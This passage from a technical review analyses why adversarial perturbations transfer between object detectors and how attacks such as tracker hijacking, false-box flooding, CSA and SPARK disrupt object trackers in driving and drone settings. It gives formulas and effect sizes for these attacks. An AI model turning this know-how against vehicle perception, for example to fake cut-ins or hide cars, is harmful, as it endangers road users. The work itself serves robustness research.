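| OSFD from Faster R-CNN | 5 | 7 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

CAA and EBAD with $\varepsilon$ = 10 have similar LPIPS scores, although CAA's largest change is more than four times as big. The attacks in the table rank in the same order by L2 as by LPIPS, but not by largest change. Winter and colleagues found perturbations hard to see below an LPIPS of 0.2 and noticed artefacts above 0.3, but they judged this by inspecting the images themselves, not through a study with viewers.

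The main comparison ran CAA and EBAD at $\varepsilon$ = 30, which made their changes more visible than OSFD's, yet OSFD transferred better. At $\varepsilon$ = 10, CAA's changes are slightly less visible than OSFD's, but CAA's effect fell from 54.7% to 23.9% on DETR and from 3.8% to 0.7% on DINO. The OSFD attack made on Mask R-CNN did the most damage to DINO, but the benchmark gives no LPIPS score to show how visible its changes were.

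The visibility scores for OSFD may overstate how visible its perturbation is. Winter and colleagues measured the largest change at the image size OSFD uses, but they measured the other scores after resizing the images to their original dimensions, and the resizing probably added differences of its own. A typical VOC photograph of 500 × 375 pixels has 562,500 colour values. If none of them changed by more than 7, the L2 distance could not exceed 5,250, but the reported averages are 7,708 and 8,256.

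## Why do attacks transfer, and why less so between some architectures?

An attack on a surrogate model changes pixels in ways that raise the surrogate's loss. It transfers if the same changes also raise the victim's loss. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why this happens between networks with different parameters, but they tested most of them on image classifiers, some far smaller than any detector.

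### The first-order account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the victim's loss $L$ on the attacked image. If $\hat\delta$ is the perturbation computed on the surrogate and is small enough, then

$$L(x+\hat\delta) \approx L(x) + \hat\delta^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x).$$

The loss rises by the inner product of the perturbation and the victim's gradient $g$. The attacker doesn't know $g$ and uses the surrogate's gradient $\hat g$ instead. If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the best single step on the surrogate is $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\hat g)$, which raises the victim's loss by

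$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \text{sign}(\hat g_i)\, g_i \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker would achieve. The table works through an image with four pixel values and $\varepsilon$ = 1.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's gradient | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Attack | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | |
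| Gradient of victim A | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | |
| Effect on victim A | +1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 3 of a possible 5 |
| Gradient of victim B | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Effect on victim B | −1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | 1 of a possible 5 |

The result here depends only on the signs of the surrogate's gradient but on both the signs and the sizes of the victim's, so it can change when the two models swap roles. An attack computed on victim A would achieve 2.5 of a possible 6.5 units on the surrogate, or 38% instead of 60%. Real detectors show such differences too. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an attack computed on RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced the mAP of the version with a PVT backbone by 75%, while the reverse attack caused a 64% reduction.

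If the budget limits the L2 distance instead of each pixel value, the achieved fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$R = \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert_2\, \lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

This is the usual measure of gradient alignment. It is 0.35 for victim A and 0.05 for victim B.

Partial alignment can lower a detector's confidence without hiding the object. In the earlier example of an objectness logit, a white-box attack with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 lowered the confidence from 0.90 to 0.16. An attack that reduces the logit by three fifths as much leaves the confidence at 0.47, so a detector with a threshold of 0.25 still reports the object. With $\varepsilon$ = 16/255, the same partial alignment would lower the confidence to 0.08. A transferred attack thus needs a larger budget than a white-box one. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, in which the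 victim kept more of its mAP than the surrogate did at 8/255.

The formula describes one small step from the clean image. Later PGD steps follow the surrogate's gradient at points where the two models' gradients may be less similar.

### Gradient alignment and simple surrogates

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that affect transfer. The first is the size of the victim's gradient, because a victim with a large gradient is easier to attack from any surrogate. The second is how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the victim's. The third is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker retrained it on a new sample of data. If it would change a lot, PGD may climb to a local peak that the victim's loss doesn't have.

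They tested the theory on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The models included linear classifiers, small neural networks and, as victims only, random forests. Each type had a strongly and a weakly regularised version, where regularisation is a training constraint that keeps the model's function smooth. Surrogates and victims were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. Strongly regularised victims were harder to attack, and strongly regularised surrogates produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Better-aligned pairs also had higher transfer relative to the white-box attack. Experiments on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

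The theory implies that a detector is a good surrogate if its gradients resemble the victim's, whatever architecture family it belongs to. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of different detectors, then optimised textures for a car in the CARLA driving simulator. A texture computed on a detector with a Swin-T transformer backbone worked better against convolutional detectors than one computed on YOLOv3, which is itself convolutional. The Swin-T detector's gradients were also more similar to those of the convolutional victims than YOLOv3's were. Gradient alignment predicts this result, but a comparison of two surrogates can't establish a general rule.

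The advice to use simple surrogates has less support. Chen and colleagues attacked four models, each in a version with ResNet-50 and one with the deeper ResNet-101, and we can compare how much these attacks damaged three models with transformer backbones. The deeper surrogate did more damage in eight of the twelve comparisons, and the shallower one did more in the other four, including all three for RetinaNet. This isn't a direct test of the advice, because Demontis and colleagues varied regularisation, while Chen and colleagues varied depth.

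### Shared adversarial directions

Another explanation, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attributes to Goodfellow and colleagues, is that different models learn similar functions, so the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact endpoint. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues asked how many such directions two models share.

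They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raise the loss enough to cause an error. Under the first-order approximation, if each must achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the effect of the best direction, their maximum number is

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, d\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. If one tenth of the best effect is enough, up to 100 separate directions will work. The more directions work on each model, the more likely the two sets are to overlap.

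Tramèr and colleagues tested two small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. On average, they found 44 perturbation directions that fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the victim. Random combinations of the directions fooled the surrogate in 99% of cases and the victim in 89%. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15 directions fooled the surrogate, and only about two of these also fooled the victim.

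They also measured the distance from an image to each model's decision boundary, where its prediction changes. In the adversarial direction, the average distance was 1.64 for one neural network, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first network's. An attack that goes slightly further than needed to fool the surrogate should therefore cross both boundaries. The experiments allowed perturbations of length 5.

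Later work on classifiers only partly supports the idea of a shared subspace. *PubDef* (2023) statistically analyzed 264 adversarial versions of each of three CIFAR-10 images, computed on many surrogates. It found some evidence that the perturbations lay in a low-dimensional space, but only for groups of robustly trained surrogates.

For detectors, this account implies that attacks should transfer better if they continue after the surrogate has failed. DAG stops once no correctly labelled proposal remains, so it should transfer worse than an attack that uses its whole budget. Using the whole budget isn't sufficient, however, since TOG did so and still transferred poorly between two versions of YOLOv3. The account also fits EBAD, which used five convolutional surrogates to produce perturbations that often fooled DETR, but neither EBAD's result nor TOG's shows how many directions the detectors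 share.

Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails. They started with a linear and a quadratic classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels in each image so that the product of their values revealed the digit. The linear model couldn't use this product, but the quadratic model relied on it. Both models were still easy to attack, but with different perturbations, which no longer transferred. Two accurate models can therefore both be vulnerable without sharing a weakness if they rely on different evidence.

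### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain the shared directions by what the models learn from their data. They define a feature $f$ as a function that turns an image into a number. With the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

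$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A feature can be predictive but fragile. Suppose a measure of fine texture averages 1 on stop signs and −1 on other signs, and a permitted perturbation can shift it by 2. The measure helps identify stop signs in clean images, but an attacker can give a typical stop sign the average value of other signs, or the reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage networks from using such features. If two networks learn the same fragile features, an attack on those features harms both.

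Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features in this sense:

1. They took an image, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier answer "cat".
3. They labelled the new image "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new classifier on a whole dataset of such images.

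The new classifier reached good accuracy on ordinary test images with their correct labels. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. The result doesn't show that all attacks work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples that don't exploit such patterns.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features depend on the same patterns as robust ones. The paper uses this relationship to create targeted attacks that transfer well between classifiers.

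If training data determined which fragile features a network learns, attacks should transfer between any detectors trained on the same images. Experiments by Chen and colleagues partly support this. All their models were trained on the same driving images, and each attack reduced the mAP of every other model. But the reductions ranged from about 17% to almost 99%, so the data can't be the only factor. The networks also differed in backbone, detection head and possibly pre-training, any of which may affect the features they use.

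The factors that help an attack transfer also seem to depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested classifiers that detect deepfakes and found that a shared backbone had more influence on the transfer of one attack, while shared pre-training and training data had more influence on another. The study didn't measure gradients or internal features, so it can't show which mechanism caused the difference.

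### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In early tests on classifiers, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk, 2021) reported low transfer between vision transformers and convolutional networks. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2022) showed that the attack method was partly responsible. Standard attacks used only a transformer's final output. Attacks that also used its intermediate layers as additional classifiers transferred better.

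There are three common explanations for the gap, and each makes a different prediction for detectors.

**Internal representations.** *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the internal features of image classifiers. Vision transformers combined information from distant parts of the image even in their early layers, whereas convolutional networks built up from small regions. An attack on local patterns may therefore affect a transformer less. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) suggests that differences in how the two architectures extract information may explain its transfer success rates, but those rates can't confirm the cause.

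This explanation should apply less to detectors built on Swin than to those built on a plain vision transformer. Swin's attention layers work within small windows, and its feature maps become coarser from stage to stage, much like those of a convolutional network. This fits OSFD's strong transfer from convolutional surrogates to a detector with Swin-T, but it doesn't explain why DINO with the larger Swin-L resisted transferred attacks.

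Attacks may transfer less well between convolutional and transformer-based detectors because convolutions respond strongly to fine detail, while self-attention averages over tokens and tends to smooth it out. If so, smoother perturbations should help mainly against transformers. Liu and colleagues' attack, which alters a car's texture, includes a loss term that smooths the texture. Without this term, the attack's success rate fell by 14.2 percentage points on convolutional detectors and 13.5 on transformer-based ones. Smoothing therefore helped about equally against both, contrary to the prediction, but changes in distance and viewing angle blur fine textures for every detector and could hide a difference.

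Attacks may transfer less well between convolutional networks and vision transformers partly because of how transformers divide the image. A vision transformer cuts it into separate squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, and converts each into one token. Convolutional filters overlap, so a pattern that fools a convolutional network may have a different effect on a transformer when the edge of a square cuts through it. This can't protect DETR with ResNet-50, whose tokens come from a convolutional feature map, and OSFD harmed it about as much as it harmed FCOS. Detectors with Swin do divide the image at the start, but into squares of only 4 × 4 pixels.

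All three explanations apply to transformers as a group, so attacks should transfer better between transformer backbones than from a transformer to a convolutional backbone. The results by Chen and colleagues can be used to check this with the victim's detection head held constant. The table shows the relative drop in mAP at $\varepsilon$ = 16/255.

| Surrogate | Victim's head | Victim with ResNet-50 | Victim with the other transformer backbone |
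|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | RetinaNet | 41% | 38% (PVT) |
| RetinaNet, PVT | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 53% (Swin-T) |

In both cases, the attack did slightly more damage to the convolutional victim. Although Swin-T and PVT are both transformers, attacks transferred no better between them than to ResNet-50. Two surrogates are a small sample, and larger transformers may behave differently.

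Classifier tests from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that transfer does not depend simply on whether a model is convolutional or transformer-based. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patch attacks from research on convolutional detectors also fooled vision transformer classifiers. The paper does not compare them with harmless or random patches, so some of the errors may come from covering part of the image.

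*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) studied classifiers that identify synthetic images, built on three transformer backbones. Attacks transferred between Swin and CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, succeeded about 56% of the time. DINOv2, a self-supervised model unrelated to the DINO detector, strongly resisted attacks made on the other two. Attacks made on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin. The paper suggests that similar pre-training goals explain the transfer between Swin and CLIP. If so, pre-training may also partly explain why DINO with Swin-L resisted attacks.

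### Techniques that improve transfer

Most methods for improving transfer try to remove the part of a perturbation that works only on the surrogate. In the four-value example, that part is the change to the third value, which raises the surrogate's loss but lowers victim A's.

**Input transformations.** The attacker computes the gradient on several randomly resized, shifted or partly hidden copies of the image and averages the results. Averaging tends to cancel gradient entries that depend on a pixel's exact position and keep those that are the same across the copies. The method should also help an attack stay effective after the kind of resizing that weakened AFOG. OSFD uses such copies and transfers strongly, but it also uses a feature-level loss, so its results don't show how much the copies contribute.

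**Momentum.** Instead of following only the current gradient, the attacker keeps a running total $m$ of the gradients from earlier rounds:

$$m^{t+1} = \mu\, m^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^t)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(m^{t+1})\big).$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier total remains. A pixel's gradients add up if they keep the same sign from round to round and cancel if the sign keeps changing. This accumulation makes the attack less likely to stop at a local peak of the surrogate's loss. Momentum might be especially useful on DETR, where the pairing of objects and predictions can change between rounds, but the comparisons by Winter and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues don't isolate its effect.

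**Ensembles.** Adding the gradients of several surrogates strengthens the directions they share. If the attacker adds a second surrogate with gradient (1, −1, −3, 1) to the first one in the example, the gradients sum to (4, −2, −1, 1.5). All four signs match those of victim A's gradient, so the attack achieves 5 of 5 units instead of 3.

The benefit of using several surrogates depends on their making different mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that attacks built on two very similar detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than attacks built on more varied pairs. Going from two to four surrogates improved transfer, but a fifth added little, which they attribute to its gradients being similar to those of the surrogates already included.

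If surrogates differ too much, their gradients can cancel each other. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues rescale the independent directions in the set of gradients so that no single model dominates. They tested the method on textures computed jointly on a Swin-T detector and a segmentation model. The average precision of Cascade R-CNN, which wasn't a surrogate in this test, fell from 89.8% to 41.2% with a plain sum of the gradients and to 28.8% with rescaling. They don't state the IoU threshold for these simulator results.

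**Feature-level losses.** Different detectors produce different outputs, but their backbones may extract similar features, so an attack on those features should transfer better than one on the final boxes and scores. OSFD's results agree with this. Liu and colleagues combined both approaches and also tested the attack without each part. The table gives the share of simulated test images in which the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

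| Attack | Surrogates | Other convolutional detectors | Other transformer-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Without detection loss | 40.7% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
| Without feature loss | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Without random hiding of texture | 70.0% | 75.9% | 73.4% |

Removing the feature loss lowered success by 18.9 points on the surrogates, more than on either group of other detectors. The feature loss therefore made the attack stronger in general, but the experiment doesn't show an additional benefit for transfer, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it improves transfer. Randomly hiding parts of the texture during optimisation, a form of input transformation, raised success by six to seven points on the surrogates and on both other groups, so the experiment doesn't show an additional benefit for transfer there either.

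The complete attack also succeeded more often on the other detectors than on its own surrogates. Gradient alignment alone is unlikely to explain this. Some detectors are probably easier to attack from any surrogate, as the first factor that Demontis and colleagues identified implies.

Attackers can also adapt the surrogate. For image classifiers, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports substantial gains from changing how gradients flow backwards through a convolutional surrogate. In the same benchmark, methods that alter tokens, attention or gradient flow in a vision transformer transferred strongly to other vision transformers. Attacks that succeeded against ordinary models didn't always succeed against defended ones.

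## What do the attacks do to object trackers?

Trackers follow objects from frame to frame, and there are two main kinds. Tracking by detection, the common choice in automated vehicles, links the boxes that a detector finds in successive frames, usually for many objects at once. Single-object tracking follows one target, which a user marks in the first frame, by searching each new frame for a region that looks the same. Drones that follow a person can work this way, and researchers have attacked them both physically and digitally.

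### How a tracker links detections

As Wu, Chan and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), trackers such as SORT store each track as a box with a position, size and shape, plus the rates at which position and size are changing. Each new frame goes through four steps:

1. Predict. A Kalman filter, which combines a motion model with noisy measurements, moves each box forward at its estimated velocity. A box at horizontal position $u$ with velocity $v$ has the predicted position $\hat u = u + v$.
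2. Match. The tracker calculates the IoU between each predicted box and each detected one. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the greatest total overlap, and the tracker rejects pairs below a threshold, often 0.3. Some trackers, such as Deep SORT, also compare appearance.
3. Update. If the matched detection lies at $z$, the filter corrects both estimates by a share of the difference:

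$$u \leftarrow \hat u + K_u (z - \hat u), \qquad v \leftarrow v + K_v (z - \hat u).$$

The gains $K_u$ and $K_v$ are larger when the filter's settings assume that the detector is accurate.

4. Create and delete tracks. A new object gets a track only after $H$ consecutive detections, which filters out brief false alarms. The tracker deletes a track only after $R$ frames without a match.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019; published at ICLR 2020) takes its main settings from earlier work. At 30 frames per second, $H$ is 6 frames and $R$ is 60.

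These rules make a few missed frames almost harmless. If the detector misses a walking pedestrian for five frames, the filter keeps moving the box at the last estimated velocity. When the detector finds the pedestrian again, the predicted box is still close to the new detection, so the match succeeds and the planner receives an unbroken track.

To delete the track, an attacker would have to hide the pedestrian for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98% of frames, based on 59 frames out of 60. Even this is too low for a reliable attack, because if each frame were independent, an attack with that success rate would hide the pedestrian in all 60 frames only about 36% of the time.

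However, the 60-frame rule protects only objects that already have a track. If a patch works from the moment an object comes into view, the attacker only has to prevent a run of six consecutive detections. A patch that hid the object in 70% of frames would delay the first track by about 65 seconds on average, again assuming that frames are independent. Real detection errors tend to come in runs, which would shorten the delay, but a detector attack with a success rate far below 98% could still keep a new object from being reported to the planner.

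### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues' attack, tracker hijacking, exploits the tracker's error correction. The attacker places a patch on a vehicle. In the first attacked frame, the patch hides the vehicle's real box and creates a false box of similar size slightly to one side. The false box still matches the existing track, so the Kalman filter treats the sideways shift as motion. In any further attacked frames, the patch only has to hide the real box while the track drifts away.

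The attacker wants the largest shift that still produces a match. If $b$ is the real box, $\delta$ the shift and $\mathcal{M}$ the matching cost, which rises as the overlap shrinks, the search is

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{M}(b+\delta,\, \text{track}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{M} \le \lambda, \;\; \text{IoU}(b+\delta,\, \text{patch}) \ge \gamma.$$

The limit $\lambda$ keeps the false box matched to the track. The second condition keeps the false box near the patch, where a perturbation affects the detector most.

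Suppose the vehicle stays still in the image, its box is 60 pixels wide, and the hijacked track has a false velocity of 5 pixels per frame. Counting only this drift, the predicted box moves as follows:

| Frames after the false detection | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in pixels | 5 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| IoU with the true position | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

After ten frames, the boxes overlap by 10 pixels out of a combined width of 110, so the IoU is about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.3, the match fails from the seventh frame. If the vehicle reappeared before then, it would match its old track and the filter would start to correct the velocity.

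An attack that creates a larger false velocity needs fewer frames. Shifting the box by 30 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.33, just enough for a match. If the filter accepted the whole shift as both a new position and one frame's motion, it would predict a box 60 pixels from the vehicle in the next frame. That box would not overlap the vehicle, so one attacked frame would be enough to prevent a match.

When the attack ends, the detector sees the vehicle normally again, but two errors remain. The hijacked track continues for up to $R$ frames without a vehicle, and the real vehicle has no track until the detector has found it in $H$ frames. Jia and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this:

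- Move-in. A parked car's track drifts into the road. For up to two seconds, the approaching vehicle's tracker reports a car cutting in, which could trigger emergency braking.
- Move-out. The track of a car ahead drifts off the road. The real car then has no track for 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

The move-in attack causes the longer-lasting error. The move-out attack could contribute to a collision if the vehicles are already close together, but a planner might not react to such a brief absence.

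Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 driving clips selected from 100 random ones in the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, with YOLOv3 as the detector. An attack succeeded if the real box no longer matched any existing track when the attack stopped. Success took two to three consecutive attacked frames on average at normal filter settings. With three attacked frames, the success rate was nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for a patch that only hid the vehicle. The hiding attack sometimes worked because the camera vehicle changed direction while the target was missing, which made the tracker's prediction wrong.

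Attacking one frame hijacked the tracker in 50% of cases when the filter's measurement-noise setting was 0.1, and in 30% when it was 0.01. The lower setting gives more weight to the detector, so relying more on the detector doesn't always make hijacking easier. Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames than move-out attacks, because a parked car already moves sideways in the image as the camera passes, and the attack creates a false velocity in the opposite direction.

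The success rate counts frames in which the patch has already fooled the detector as intended. Hiding the real box while creating a false one in a chosen place is harder than just hiding the real one. The patch also changes from one attacked frame to the next, which an ordinary printed patch can't do. Jia and colleagues edited recorded video and left physical tests to future work. Physical attacks on trackers were still a small part of the literature in 2026. Li and colleagues list seven tracker attacks in their table of visual attacks and class only two as physical. Those two were tested using a simulator and recorded driving datasets.

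### Flooding the tracker with false boxes

An attacker can also overwhelm a tracker with false detections for as long as the attack lasts. Wu and colleagues did this in the CARLA driving simulator with a loss similar to Daedalus's, which raises the confidence of every candidate box and shrinks it. They took one gradient step per frame, carried the perturbation into the next, and continued for 300 frames on each of seven maps. The perturbation budget was 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

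The attacks lowered the trackers' HOTA score, which combines two scores at each overlap threshold as $\sqrt{\text{DetA} \cdot \text{AssA}}$. DetA measures how well the tracker detects objects, and AssA how consistently it maintains their identities. For four trackers using YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, which produced fewer but larger false boxes, the trackers still scored 25–27%. The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of tracker. The four trackers scored similarly under attack, although two of them, Deep SORT and Strong SORT, also use appearance.

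Another score, MOTA, counts every error against the number of real objects:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed} + \text{false} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{real objects}}.$$

It has no lower limit. The worst result was −773%, or almost nine errors for every real object.

Wu and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise the tracker. This appears to contradict the title of Jia and colleagues' paper, but the two experiments differ in duration. A few frames of missed detections leave the tracking rules intact, whereas hundreds of frames of false boxes give many of those boxes time to become tracks. Wu and colleagues also saw little effect in the first frames, when false boxes were still rare.

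A single universal perturbation, trained on one map and added to every frame, also lowered the scores, but less than the frame-by-frame attack did. YOLOv3 labeled most of the resulting false objects as birds, and YOLOv4 labeled most of them as chairs, so a driving system that tracks only vehicles would filter many of them out.

### Transformer trackers for many objects

Some newer trackers combine detection and linking in one transformer. In MOTR and its successors, each tracked object has its own query, which the network passes from frame to frame and updates using each new frame. Other queries detect new objects. These trackers need neither a Kalman filter nor a separate matching step.

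Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, identify two possible weaknesses. The number of queries is fixed, so false tracks can use up places that real objects need. An error in a query can also affect later frames, because each query depends on its previous state. Their two attacks target these points:

- Query flooding raises the confidence of unused queries. It also makes them resemble earlier real tracks, so that the false tracks persist.
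- Memory corruption reduces the similarity between a query's current and previous states, and shrinks the vectors of real tracks towards zero.

They compared both with Daedalus, tracker hijacking and F&F, which induces missed and false detections. The table gives HOTA on MOT20, a dataset of dense crowds, for perturbations of at most 8/255.

| Tracker | Clean | Daedalus | Hijacking | F&F | Memory corruption | Query flooding |
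|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.1% | 42.1% | 43.6% | 41.4% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| MOTRv2 | 59.6% | 29.3% | 58.3% | 58.9% | 56.7% | 29.6% |
| MeMOTR | 69.6% | 62.5% | 57.2% | 44.5% | 37.7% | 57.7% |
| Samba | 62.5% | 59.9% | 54.7% | 60.1% | 54.9% | 46.9% |
| CO-MOT | 64.3% | 33.5% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 49.3% | 33.4% |

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for tracking by detection are ineffective against these trackers, but the table only partly supports this. Hijacking lowered MOTRv2's score by only about one point, but it lowered the scores of MOTR and MeMOTR by 11 to 12 points. Daedalus was as strong as the best new attack on MOTRv2 and CO-MOT. The new attacks are clearly stronger against MeMOTR and Samba, which both have an explicit long-term memory. Samba's 46.9% should be treated with caution, because the detection and association scores beside it, 12.4% and 66.3%,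 imply a HOTA of no more than about 29%.

In one example, an attack on a single frame of a MOT17 video made MeMOTR lose all its tracks in the next frame. It didn't begin to form new tracks until 15 frames after the attack, although every frame in between was clean. Hijacking can also cause a lasting error in a tracker with a Kalman filter, but here the attacker didn't have to choose a false velocity.

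### Following one chosen target

Before transformers, many single-object trackers were Siamese networks, which process two image crops with the same backbone. *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes SiamRPN++, a frequently attacked example. The first crop, the template, shows the target in the first frame. The second, the search region, comes from the current frame and is centred on the target's last known position. The network compares the crops' features to produce a heatmap of likely positions and a set of box corrections. The tracker takes the highest-scoring position as the target's location.

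An error can reinforce itself. If the predicted box moves off the target or shrinks, the next search region does too. Once the target lies outside that region, the tracker can't find it, even in a clean frame, unless the target moves back in.

The Cooling-Shrinking Attack (CSA) exploits both effects. Yan and colleagues trained a generator network to add a faint perturbation to either the template or the search region. At the $N$ positions where the clean heatmap shows the target, the training minimises

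$$L_C = \tfrac{1}{N}\max(f_+ - f_-,\, m_c), \qquad L_S = \tfrac{1}{N}\max(R_w,\, m_w) + \tfrac{1}{N}\max(R_h,\, m_h).$$

The first loss "cools" the heatmap by lowering the target score $f_+$ relative to the background score $f_-$. The second shrinks the box through its width and height corrections, $R_w$ and $R_h$. The margins $m$, all set to −5, stop the losses from falling further, which helps keep the perturbation small. After training, the generator produces a perturbation in one pass, without calculating gradients.

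*SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead optimises the perturbation during the video. The attack either pushes the tracker off the target or makes it follow a path the attacker chooses. To push the tracker off, it lowers the true box's score until a box that doesn't overlap it scores higher. Each frame's perturbation builds on those from up to 30 earlier frames, so a few new optimisation steps are usually enough. A penalty favours small, sparse changes.

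Guo and colleagues compared how well SPARK and simpler attacks could make a SiamRPN tracker follow a false path in OTB100, a standard set of tracking videos. Pixel changes are measured on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean pixel change | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step on every frame | 8.0% | 1.24 | 56 ms |
| Ten gradient steps on every frame | 69.6% | 5.88 | 326 ms |
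| Ten steps, with each result reused until the next attacked frame | 53.7% | 3.36 | 190 ms |
| SPARK | 78.9% | 1.04 | 62 ms |

The third attack computes a perturbation every tenth frame and reuses it on the frames in between. Its success rate suggests that a perturbation can remain useful for several frames when the scene changes slowly. But the paper lists an average of 4.6 steps per frame for this attack, while ten steps every tenth frame would average only one. The attack may therefore have computed perturbations more often than described.

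SPARK and the training of CSA's generator both require a tracker's gradients, but the black-box method in *IoU Attack* (2021) needs only the predicted box. It adds noise in small steps and keeps changes that reduce a weighted sum of two overlaps. One is the box's overlap with the tracker's original prediction for the same frame, and the other is its overlap with the box from the previous frame. The second overlap helps the attack disrupt the target's motion over time.

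### Do transformer trackers resist better?

*Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) tests four attacks on seven single-object trackers. The fourth, RTAA, is a white-box attack that reverses the labels of the tracker's candidate boxes and shifts the boxes. The table shows the relative drop in average overlap on the GOT-10k dataset. A dash means the attack could not run on that tracker.

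| Tracker | Type | Clean overlap | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | transformer | 0.729 | 18.1% | 1.8% | – | – |
| TransT | transformer | 0.723 | 26.4% | 6.1% | 81.1% | 93.4% |
| MixFormer | transformer | 0.696 | 10.2% | 8.3% | – | – |
| PrDiMP | discriminative | 0.645 | 9.3% | – | – | – |
| DiMP | discriminative | 0.602 | 8.8% | – | – | – |
| SiamRPN | Siamese | 0.406 | 10.3% | 5.9% | 31.3% | 92.1% |
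| DaSiamRPN | Siamese | 0.389 | 17.7% | 19.3% | 34.4% | 90.5% |

Discriminative trackers learn to separate the target from its background during the video. They lost the smallest share of their overlap under the IoU Attack, while the transformers lost between 10% and 26%. MixFormer still had the highest overlap after the attack, at 0.625, because it started from a much higher score than the older trackers. The small drops under CSA are weak evidence that transformers are robust, since Nokabadi and colleagues used perturbations made for SiamRPN++, and these also transferred poorly to SiamRPN.

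In the white-box setting, TransT was no more robust than the Siamese trackers. RTAA reduced TransT's overlap to 0.048, and SPARK harmed TransT far more than it harmed the Siamese trackers. SPARK was also tested on TransT-SEG, a version that also outlines the target, and cut its expected overlap on the VOT2022 benchmark from 0.299 to 0.012.

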